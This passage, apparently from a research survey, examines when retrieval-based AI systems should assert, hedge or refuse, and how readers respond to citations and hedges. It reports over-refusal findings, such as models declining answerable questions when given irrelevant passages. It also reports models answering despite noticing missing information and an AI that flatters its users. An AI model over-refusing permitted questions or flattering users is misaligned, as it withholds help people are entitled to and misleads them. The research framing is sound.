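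A single document can mislead a reader even if it contains no errors. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) opens with a patient who had a heart transplant three months ago and asks an AI system when it will be safe to travel abroad. The recommended wait could be three, six or twelve months, depending on which hospital's handbook the system retrieves. Each answer would sound equally certain, and the patient would not learn from it that other hospitals advise differently.

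To find out how common such differences are, the researchers collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 American transplant centers and 1,115 questions, many from patient forums. A language model, Qwen3-32B, answered each question from one handbook at a time, without outside medical knowledge, and then compared the answers in pairs.

The first report counted 5.7 million comparisons. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026), counts each pair once, which leaves 1.77 million. In most of these, at least one handbook didn't answer the question. The other 156,876 pairs divided as follows.

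| How the two answers compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 57.3% |
| Same advice | 22.9% |
| Substantially different advice | 19.8% |
| Directly opposite advice | 0.06% |

Hospitals rarely contradicted each other outright, but about one pair in five could have led patients to act differently. An earlier version of the study, *When Documents Disagree* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), found that the recommended frequency of blood tests ranged from weekly to once every few months. It concluded that choosing which document a system retrieves amounts to making a clinical decision.

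The one-in-five figure is approximate. Two people who labelled 200 of the pairs agreed on only 73% of them. Where they agreed, the model gave the same label 87.7% of the time, but it was less reliable at distinguishing differences in detail from differences in advice. Some differences may come from retrieval mistakes, and others are medically appropriate. For example, a lung patient may need blood tests on a different schedule from a kidney patient.

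Missing information was more common than disagreement. The model found no answer in the handbook for 73.6% of the 48,056 question-handbook pairs, and for 82.1% of the pairs about reproductive health. If a patient's own handbook has nothing on pregnancy, a system that searches more widely may answer from another hospital's handbook.

The best response here, which differs from the one for the footbridge, is to name the source: "Your transplant center's heart handbook advises waiting six months. Other centers recommend different periods, so check with your transplant team before you book." The system can write the second sentence only if it has looked at other handbooks. Withholding the advice until another hospital agreed could do harm, because the patient's own transplant center has authority over their care. "Probably six months" would be misleading, because the handbook states its recommendation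 without qualification. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the hospital, organ and stage of care attached to each piece of advice, so that a patient waiting for a kidney doesn't receive instructions meant for someone recovering from a heart transplant.

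## What caution costs in true answers lost

Suppose a system finds a hundred pages like the history society's, each with a 60% chance of being right. If it repeats them all, it gives about 60 true answers and 40 false ones. If it refuses every time, it avoids the errors but loses the true answers. Whether refusing is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When to refuse, hedge or assert

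Suppose a plain assertion earns 1 point if it is true and loses 3 if it is false. A hedged answer earns only 0.7 if true, because the reader can do less with it, but loses only 1 if false, because the reader had some warning. A refusal earns nothing. These values are invented, but any system that chooses between the three responses is implicitly using some such values. If $p$ is the chance that the claim is true, the average scores are:

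$$\text{assert: } p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3 \qquad \text{hedge: } 0.7p - (1-p) = 1.7p - 1 \qquad \text{refuse: } 0$$

Hedging beats refusing when $1.7p > 1$, so when $p$ is above about 0.59. Asserting beats hedging when $4p - 3 > 1.7p - 1$, so when $p$ is above about 0.87. The table applies these comparisons to four of the probabilities calculated earlier with Bayes' rule.

| Evidence | Chance of being true | Assert | Hedge | Best response |
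|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary page | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.02 | Hedge, barely |
| Two pages, 50% chance of a copy | 0.69 | −0.24 | 0.17 | Hedge |
| Two independent pages | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Assert |
| One strong source | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Assert |

A rule that asserts claims with two links and refuses claims with one makes the best choice only for the claim from two independent pages. Refusing the claim from one ordinary page loses almost nothing, but the rule's other two mistakes are serious. Asserting the claim from two possibly related pages loses points on average, and refusing claims from the strong source withholds 94 true answers in every hundred to avoid six errors.

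With 100 claims of each kind, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Assert everything | 52 |
| Assert if there are two pages, otherwise refuse | 36 |
| Assert if there are two independent pages, otherwise refuse | 60 |
| Hedge everything | 132 |
| Choose the best response for each claim | 155 |

Counting pages scores lower here than asserting everything, and a perfect test of independence scores only slightly higher. Hedging everything gets most of the available points. These results depend on the equal mix of claims. If most lone pages were only 30% likely to be right, refusing to answer from them would be the best policy.

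The result also depends on how much a hedged answer is worth. If a true hedged answer were worth less than a third of a point, hedging would never be the best choice, and the system should refuse below 0.75 and assert above it. A qualified answer probably scores about the same as a hedged one, but it also lets readers weigh how much an error would matter to them, which the system usually doesn't know.

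### When errors cost more

If every false answer costs $k$ times as much, the system should hedge above $k/(k+0.7)$ and assert above $2k/(2k+0.3)$.

| Cost of errors | Refuse below | Assert above | Response at 0.60, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.42 | 0.77 | Hedge, hedge, assert, assert |
| As above | 0.59 | 0.87 | Hedge, hedge, assert, assert |
| Three times as much | 0.81 | 0.95 | Refuse, refuse, hedge, hedge |
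| Ten times as much | 0.93 | 0.99 | Refuse, refuse, refuse, hedge |

A wrong maximum dose might well be ten times worse than a wrong date for a footbridge. If so, two independent ordinary pages would not be enough for even a hedged answer about the dose, and one strong source would only just be enough.

But refusing has a downside in medicine too, as in the earlier example of someone deciding tonight whether to take two medicines together. If errors are penalized ten times as heavily, a 5-point penalty for refusing lowers the probability above which hedging beats refusing from 0.93 to 0.47. The harm from an error also depends on whether the claim is a warning or a reassurance. A false warning about the two medicines may mean a night of avoidable pain, while a false reassurance could kill someone. A system should therefore be willing to repeat a single page's warning at a much lower probability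 of being true than a single page's claim that the combination is safe.

### What a two-source rule did to true claims

Metales and colleagues, whose tests of copied news appear earlier, also simulated a small language model that keeps learning from the news. In each run, reports delivered 500 true claims and 171 lies over 30 simulated days. Half of the true claims each came from a single chain, meaning one original report and any copies of it, and the rest each came from two or three separate chains. Each lie came from one report and ten word-for-word copies. A simulated detector recognized 92% of copies.

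| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | Copied lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% |
| Wait for three reports | 25% | 100% |
| Wait for two separate chains | 50% | 57% |

The last rule is close to the historians' rule, but it did poorly. By these figures, about 28% of the claims it accepted were lies, compared with 25% of all claims in the stream. Accepting everything would have given the model a slightly more accurate set of claims and twice as many true ones.

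The researchers then changed the share of true claims that had only one source. For these runs they assumed a slightly better detector, which caught 95% of copies.

| True claims with a single source | True claims accepted by the two-chain rule |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |

In all three cases, the rule still let in 43% to 46% of the copied lies. It also rejects every true claim that has only one source, because it requires two. On obscure subjects, most true claims may have only one source, so the rule would discard most of what the system could have told people.

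The rule admits so many lies because each copy the detector misses looks like a new source, and one miss is enough. If the detector catches 92% of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

which matches the share of lies that got through. With 20 copies the chance rises to 81%, so a liar gains by publishing more. To keep it down to 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to catch 99.5% of them.

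This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster. The researchers also inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran working detectors on them, including the test that compares names, dates and numbers. The two-chain rule then admitted only 1% of copied lies and 10% of those that a language model had reworded. The 1% makes the rule look better than it is, because the researchers had used one of the same detectors to find the copied articles. The rule admitted 45% when the language model added invented details, and 99% when two sources told the same lie without copying each other. It still accepted only half of the true claims. Better detection keeps out many more lies but doesn't help the rule accept a true claim that has only one source.

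A gentler use of the detector is to remove the copies and have a model judge what remains. In the test with real articles, this reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57% to 9%, and the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. In the simulation, the loss stayed below 3 points even when 80% of true claims had a single source. But phi4 rejected about half of the true claims even with the copies left in. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 84% of the true claims in the simulation, along with 65% of the copied lies. Removing copies corrects the count of sources, but the model still has to judge whether a single report is believable.

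### Whether models refuse at the right time

The thresholds are useful only if a model refuses when the evidence is weak and answers when it is strong. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that models refused less often when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

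Some of that fall is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. The researchers called a question's documents sufficient if they contained enough information for a plausible answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each question's documents were sufficient, and it agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 difficult examples. More worryingly, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the same researchers, reports that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly when the documents were insufficient.

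Refusing whenever the documents are insufficient would lose many correct answers, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple program to predict errors from whether the documents were labelled sufficient and how confident the model was. A developer can set how much predicted risk to tolerate, with a strict limit for medicine and a loose one for creative writing. Among the questions that the models still answered, this method raised the share of correct answers by up to 10%.

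This label doesn't help with the footbridge, however. The history society's page gives a year, so the page is sufficient by definition, even if the year is wrong.

#### When irrelevant documents cause refusals

Other studies found the opposite effect. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, measured over-refusal, the share of questions a model could answer on its own but declined. They tested the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on factual questions in Chinese, then used two methods to train it to refuse. R-tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong without documents. The second method adds irrelevant passages to the training examples and teaches the model to answer if it already knows the answer and refuse otherwise.

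| Version of the model | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Training with irrelevant passages | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Given ten useless passages, the original model refused over a third of the questions it could answer without help, and R-tuning nearly doubled that share. The last column, where only one passage contains the answer, is the closest to relying on a single document. The original model never refused there, but after the training that helped most with irrelevant passages, it refused 17.1% of the questions it could answer without help. Training a model to be cautious in one situation can make it too cautious in another.

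Zhou and colleagues reduced over-refusal by first checking whether the model could answer without the passages. They sampled 16 answers to each question and treated agreement among them as confidence. If confidence was high, the model answered without using the passages, and it could refuse only if confidence was low. With ten irrelevant passages, this lowered over-refusal in the last version to 17.6%, from 46.2% with a single confidence threshold. The method depends on the model having an answer in memory, which it won't have for the footbridge.

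Newer models have the same problem. In tests for *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, adding the top five search results to the question raised the refusal rate from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. Both models scored lower than without search results, because they declined to answer from memory when the results lacked the figure.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every question, so adding them could only lower its refusal rate. The original Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it knew, which left room only for an increase. The tests also used different instructions and kinds of questions, so neither result shows how retrieval affects refusals in general.

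#### Refusing when nothing can be known

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on questions they clearly should have declined. They gave 27 models a copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on March 31, 2025, and asked 300 questions about things that only later pages describe. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives. Gemma 4 correctly replied that the passages listed only other kinds of armor. Llama 3.3, without any documents, made up an answer of 8 (the correct answer is 4). Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and so gave 0 points.

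Thakur and colleagues call this last kind of answer a premise denial and don't count it as a correct refusal. In its revised answer about hot dogs, Google similarly stated that no such journalists were known. For the footbridge, the equivalent would be "The town has no footbridge", a new claim with even less support than the date.

One round of retrieval made models acknowledge missing information more often in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Larger models answered more accurately when the wiki covered the question, but neither larger nor newer models were better at acknowledging missing information.

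*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out essential information. In its experiments with further training, models often recognized that something was missing and answered anyway. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' models noticed conflicts in their reasoning but left them out of their answers.

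A wrong page is even harder to handle when no other source contradicts it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and told small models to abstain if the context was misleading. The instruction failed. It probably couldn't have worked for facts the models didn't know, because nothing in the altered passage shows that it is wrong.

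### Whether a stated confidence can be trusted

A system that hedges needs a reasonably accurate value for $p$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models for an answer and a percentage after giving them three Wikipedia passages per question. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

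Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and half its answers are right, the error is 0.4. Every model's average error across four question sets was above 0.4.

An error that large makes the thresholds useless. The system would assert the date at a stated 90%, but if the true figure is 50%, it should refuse.

The researchers then controlled what the passages contained. Adding two passages that contradicted a correct one raised the calibration error of two models by about a third but hardly changed their stated confidence. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

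NOVA is a training method that aims to correct this with about 2,000 examples. The model first judges whether each passage answers the question and whether the passages agree, then gives an answer and its confidence as a percentage. It learns to ignore irrelevant passages, and to rely on its memory if the passages conflict or don't help. This cut the average calibration error by about 0.11, but the error was still large, at between 0.26 and 0.34 depending on the model.

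In NOVA's training examples, a passage that gave the wrong answer always appeared with a correct passage that contradicted it. Whenever only one passage answered the question, it was right. A model could learn from this to place high confidence in any uncontradicted passage, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would want. Adding examples with a lone false passage might help, if they also gave the model some clue to the quality of the source.

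#### Choosing the hedging words

Once a system has a probability, it still has to put it into words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a method called RALC that does this in three steps:

1. It estimates the model's confidence, for example by sampling 20 answers and checking how many agree.
2. It corrects that estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known.
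3. It looks up hedging phrases that convey about the corrected probability, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

The correction in the second step is

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ is the original estimate, $\text{logit}(\mu)$ is the logarithm of its odds, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The fitting process chooses $w$ and $b$. If $w$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0, an overconfident 90% becomes 75%, and the answer might change from "almost certainly 1931" to "probably 1931".

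On questions like those used for fitting, RALC reduced calibration error by up to 58%. It also reduced by up to 66% a measure of how much the true answer would surprise a reader who had trusted the wording. It did better than telling the model to hedge. It also beat giving the rewriting model the target probability and letting it choose its own words, so the list of phrases seems to help.

The correction is less effective on questions unlike those it was fitted to. On SQuAD, a reading test, RALC cut calibration error by almost 60% with a formula fitted to SQuAD, but the improvement was only about 30% when the researchers moved a formula between SQuAD and a multiple-choice exam. Three small language models served as the readers and rated how confident each phrase sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked those ratings against human ones but didn't test whether people made better decisions with the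 rewritten answers.

RALC's first step is its weak point in the footbridge case. If the model has only the history society's page, all 20 samples will probably give 1931, and the first step will turn this agreement into an estimate of near certainty. The correction lowers all such estimates by the same amount, whether the date comes from one volunteer's page or five archives. RALC would need an estimate that took account of the sources to produce a useful "probably".

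### Searching again before answering

If one page isn't enough, the system can look for another before it decides. The scores above give a rough value for doing so. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an independent page will contain the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. With one ordinary page in hand, the system has a 40% chance of finding the claim confirmed, which raises its probability to 0.90. Otherwise the probability falls to 0.40 and the system should refuse. The average score is

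$$0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.24$$

compared with 0.02 for hedging at once. The search is therefore worth making if it costs less than 0.22 points in time and money. If the second page has an even chance of being a copy, the gain shrinks to about 0.10.

The same search has no value for a claim from a strong source. Confirmation would raise the claim's probability from 0.94 to about 0.99, and failure to confirm it would lower the probability to 0.87, where asserting is still as good as hedging. Since neither result would improve the response, the system should answer immediately. If errors were ten times as harmful, though, confirmation would turn a hedged answer into an assertion, so a medical system might have good reason to search again.

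In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With up to ten searches per question, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable ones that models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

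To compare costs, the researchers calculated the cost of each correct response, counting a correct refusal as correct:

$$\text{cost per correct response} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model writes, $x$ is the number it reads, and $s$ is the number of searches. One search that returns 4,000 tokens therefore counts as much as writing 1,500. On average, allowing searches doubled the cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. OpenAI's o4-mini gained most from its first search and almost nothing after about seven. Its cost kept rising, and it became steadily worse at declining questions that had no answer.

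Further searching can also make a model less likely to refuse when it has found no answer. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval when they rated their passages insufficient. This lowered correct refusals in 30 of 40 combinations, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The wiki contained no answer to the questions the models should have refused, so extra rounds could only add more text that didn't answer them.

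Repeated searches can also measure how stable an answer is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) tested R2C, a system that has a model repeatedly rephrase its queries, question what it found and check its final answer. R2C's confidence is the share of these attempts that reach the same answer, and it refuses if the share is too low. On average, it chose correctly between answering and refusing 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a similar method that didn't vary the searches in this way. R2C retrieved about 25 different documents for each confidence score.

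R2C would catch an answer that depends on the wording of a single query. But if the history society's page is the only one about the footbridge, every version of the query will lead to it, and the system will report full agreement. It would have to trace the answers to their original sources before counting that agreement as support.

The significance of an unsuccessful search depends on where the system looked. If the council's minutes for 1931 are online and complete but don't mention a new bridge, that is evidence against the date, and the system may need to refuse. If the search returned only pages about other bridges, it provides almost no evidence about this one. The probability stays near 60%, and the system should stop searching and give the hedged or qualified answer it could have given at the start.

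## What readers do with citations, warnings and hedges

A hedged or qualified answer does more good than an unqualified one only if it leads readers to believe the claim less, check it or use it more carefully. A refusal protects even inattentive readers, because it gives them no claim to believe. The choice between these policies therefore depends partly on how readers respond to hedges and qualifications.

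### How often readers open a source

For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked ordinary search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview. The 1% figure covers only clicks on the first three links in each overview, and on a phone an overview may show no links until the user asks for more.

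People check more often in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge answers from nine AI systems. In two other experiments, people had to reach their own answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), and Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people medical questions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026).

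| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a cited link | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
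| Villavicencio and colleagues | Clicking a link, in the group that saw no uncertainty | 55.7% of questions |

The highest rates come from people whose task was to get the answer right, so the 1% is probably the best estimate for everyday searching. Rates also vary widely between people. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, and 45 clicked every time they had the chance.

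Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time. This is consistent with the 1% figure, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred also checks some of the time. With a rate that low, a developer can't put "only one page gives this date" behind a link and expect many people to read it, so the disclosure has to be in the answer itself.

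### What a citation does to belief

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations after each answer. For some participants the citations were relevant web pages, and for others they came from earlier participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer. Average trust, rated from 1 to 10, was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

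Readers trusted an answer with one link about as much as an answer with five, so they didn't treat having only one source as a warning. They were also less likely to check it. Of the 96 people who saw one citation per answer, 24 checked at least once, compared with 59 of the 101 who saw five. Some of that gap may exist only because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five links than a single link.

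Relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, and random ones by about 0.13.

People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. The researchers had expected less trusting people to check more, on the theory that trusting someone means monitoring them less. The study also counted seeing a web address as checking, even if the person didn't read the page.

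*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. Adding references raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. Invalid and invented references raised trust as much as real ones. This is worse than what Ding and colleagues found, perhaps because an invented reference can look relevant, while the web address of a random one often refers to another subject.

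Kim and colleagues measured both how people used AI answers and how they rated them. Participants answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
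| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed more with the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, whereas explanations increased agreement with both. This is the best evidence that links can help readers and not just reassure them.

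The benefit probably doesn't carry over to answers whose only source is wrong. Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, a reader who opened a link could find the right answer there. Even so, among people given a wrong answer, only 37.0% of those who clicked on a source ended up with the right one, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. If the history society's page has a typing error, a reader who opens the link will find the same wrong date and feel more certain of it. Checking would help more with the Brownsville company's website, where a careful visitor might notice that something was wrong.

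These results favor policies that rely less on the reader's judgment. If a link persuades people whether or not the source is reliable, the system has to judge the source before showing the claim, or withhold the claim. The results also count against stating a claim without qualification and adding a link, as many systems do now.

### What hedges do to belief

The wording of a hedge affects how well it works. Villavicencio and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

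In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that readers overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports hedging, provided that the hedge gives readers information about the source, which a model's internal confidence may not.

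Newer experiments have mostly found small or mixed effects. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Belief averaged 3.77 for answers labelled high-confidence and 3.62 for those labelled low-confidence, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect didn't differ detectably between the forms of label, so even a drop from 85% to 30% seems to have changed belief little. Low-confidence labels lowered belief in true and false answers by about the same amount.

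That looks like far too small a discount, though a five-point rating doesn't translate directly into a probability. Participants also had no decision to make and saw only one answer each, so they had little reason to consider the label. The same researchers interviewed eight young users and found that they understood percentages differently. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of it that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. Readers are less likely to misunderstand "According to the local history society" in these ways.

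Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on medical questions. They showed each display to a group of 48 people, and a fourth group of 48 saw no uncertainty display. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate.

- A bar with one percentage for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI.
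- A diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning reduced checking. People clicked links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%.
- Highlighting on uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

The second result points to a risk in showing detailed grades like those intelligence officers use. Readers may take a careful display of doubt as a sign that somebody has already done the checking.

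Li and Aral also highlighted uncertain passages, and their participants trusted the answers less, even when the display marked confident passages in green as well as uncertain ones in orange. People who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results, so they seem to have lost interest when they saw signs of doubt.

#### Why an equal discount is not enough

The scoring system from the previous section shows why it matters that hedges lower belief in true and false claims alike. There, an assertion with probability $p$ of being true earned 1 point if true and lost 3 if false, an average of $4p - 3$. Suppose a hedge leads readers to act on only a share $a$ of claims, whether or not they are true. The average score is then

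$$a\,(4p - 3)$$

which always lies between the score for asserting and the zero for refusing. If $p$ is 0.6 and readers act on half the claims, the hedge scores −0.30, better than −0.60 for asserting but worse than refusing. If $p$ is 0.9, it scores 0.30, and asserting would have scored 0.60. A hedge that readers apply equally to everything is never the best choice.

The earlier values for a hedged answer, 0.7 if true and −1 if false, were more generous. If a hedge works only by changing how often people act, those values hold only if readers act on 70% of true hedged claims and a third of false ones. Nothing in these experiments suggests that ordinary readers come close to that.

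Hedging can still be worthwhile if readers have different things at stake, like the pupil and the engineer in the earlier example. A little evidence suggests that people take the stakes into account. Participants in the screenshot experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than other answers, whatever label the answers carried.

### Whether readers keep noticing warnings

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users. The two more explicit labels made people see the AI as slightly less trustworthy and objective, but did not reduce its influence on them. An experiment on a "one source" label that measured only trust could therefore find an effect even if the label changed no one's decisions.

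Labels may work better when they give readers new information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which telling people they were talking to an AI had no effect, but also telling them that it was trying to persuade them did. Of the participants who saw no label, 29.5% later claimed to remember one. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is now so familiar that it may be as uninformative as the label that only identified the AI. A note such as "I found no other source for the date" at least gives readers information about the particular answer.

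Labelling some answers can also change how readers judge the unlabelled ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable, even after someone explains how the labels work. This "implied truth effect" could be a serious problem for single-source labels. If a system labels the history society's date but cites four copied blogs without comment for another claim, readers may conclude that the second claim has passed a check. A system that correctly labels single sources but can't detect copies could therefore make false corroboration more convincing.

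Participants in these experiments saw between one and ten answers, too few to show whether people stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times. Ding and colleagues found that people examined citations about as often at the end of ten questions as at the beginning, but the ten questions took a median of only 17 minutes, and the finding may not apply to warnings. The earlier advice to label only disputable claims is still sensible, though it rests on a guess that people stop noticing warnings they see often.

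Google has tried something close to a single-source label. For some searches, it put a banner above the results warning that they might not include reliable information. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson and Williams collected results for 1.4 million queries and found that these banners were rare and came and went even when the results hardly changed. Their models identified 29 to 58 times as many searches with similarly poor results. The banners stopped appearing in their data in August 2024. Because the banners were so rare, readers had little chance to get used to them, but the absence of one was little reason to think the results were reliable.

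### The missing trial

None of these experiments tests the sentence "I found no other source" on its own. Warren and colleagues came closest with one of their low-confidence messages, which they added to a gardening answer. It read "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advised readers to double-check. But they analyzed it together with other labels, and their versions for physics and medicine mentioned disagreement instead. There may be no published test of such a label in AI answers. The older and broader research on how people read news may include a closer test.

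A suitable trial would randomly assign people to five groups and give them answers to the same obscure questions. Four groups would each get one form of answer (asserted, hedged, qualified or refused), worded like the earlier footbridge examples. The fifth would get the qualified answer without the sentence "I found no other source for the date", so comparing it with the full version would isolate the effect of the disclosure. Every form except the refusal would include a link to the source.

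The questions should come from real web pages that are the only ones on their subject, and the researchers should use paper archives to establish beforehand which claims are true. Suppose 60% of them are. Some pages should come from careful organizations and others from anonymous blogs, because the main argument for naming a source is that readers can judge it. Each participant should also see a few well-supported answers without labels, to test for the implied truth effect.

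Participants could open the link and search the web, as they can at home. They would then answer each question or leave it blank, and say how likely their answer was to be right. A correct answer would score the same as a true assertion did above, a wrong answer the same as a false one, and a blank would score zero. Each person's payment would depend on their total score. The refusal group would show how many people find the page themselves.

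For the four groups that see a claim, let $t$ be the average probability, in percent, that readers give to the true claims and $f$ the average for the false ones. Two quantities then matter:

$$\text{over-trust} = 0.6\,t + 0.4\,f - 60 \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination} = t - f$$

If 60% of the claims are true and readers of the flat answers give true and false claims alike an 85% chance of being true, over-trust is 25 points. A disclosure that lowered readers' confidence to 60% would remove the over-trust, and one that lowered it to 40% would make them trust the claims too little. Neither would improve discrimination, which is readers' ability to tell true claims from false ones, because the same disclosure appears on every lone-source claim. Discrimination would improve only if readers judged the named source well or found other evidence.

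Now let $a$ be the share of true claims that readers adopt as their answer, and $b$ the share of false ones. For every hundred claims, the score is

$$60a - 3 \times 40b = 60a - 120b$$

so disclosure beats a refusal that leaves every answer blank only if readers adopt true claims more than twice as often as false ones. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty agreed with 82.7% of correct answers and 51.7% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. With Theta's sources but no explanation, the ratio was 1.1. Those participants had to choose an answer and couldn't leave it blank, so the ratios are only a rough guide. If a wrong answer cost just 1 point, though, disclosure would win even if readers made no distinction at all. The trial should therefore report results for several penalties.

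The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, with one rating per person, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{21}{d^2}$$

people. If the disclosure has as small an effect as the confidence labels did, about a sixth of a standard deviation, that comes to roughly 760 per group, or 3,800 in all. Warren and colleagues recruited more than that.

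A follow-up lasting several weeks could test habituation by showing some people the disclosure on every answer and others only on disputable claims. A search company or publisher could run it with its own users. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes how The Washington Post did something similar before launching its AI search in 2024, by randomly assigning 37,561 readers to ordinary search results or to results with an AI answer on top. The company running the follow-up could count clicks and repeat searches, but it would still have to ask some users what they had come to believe.
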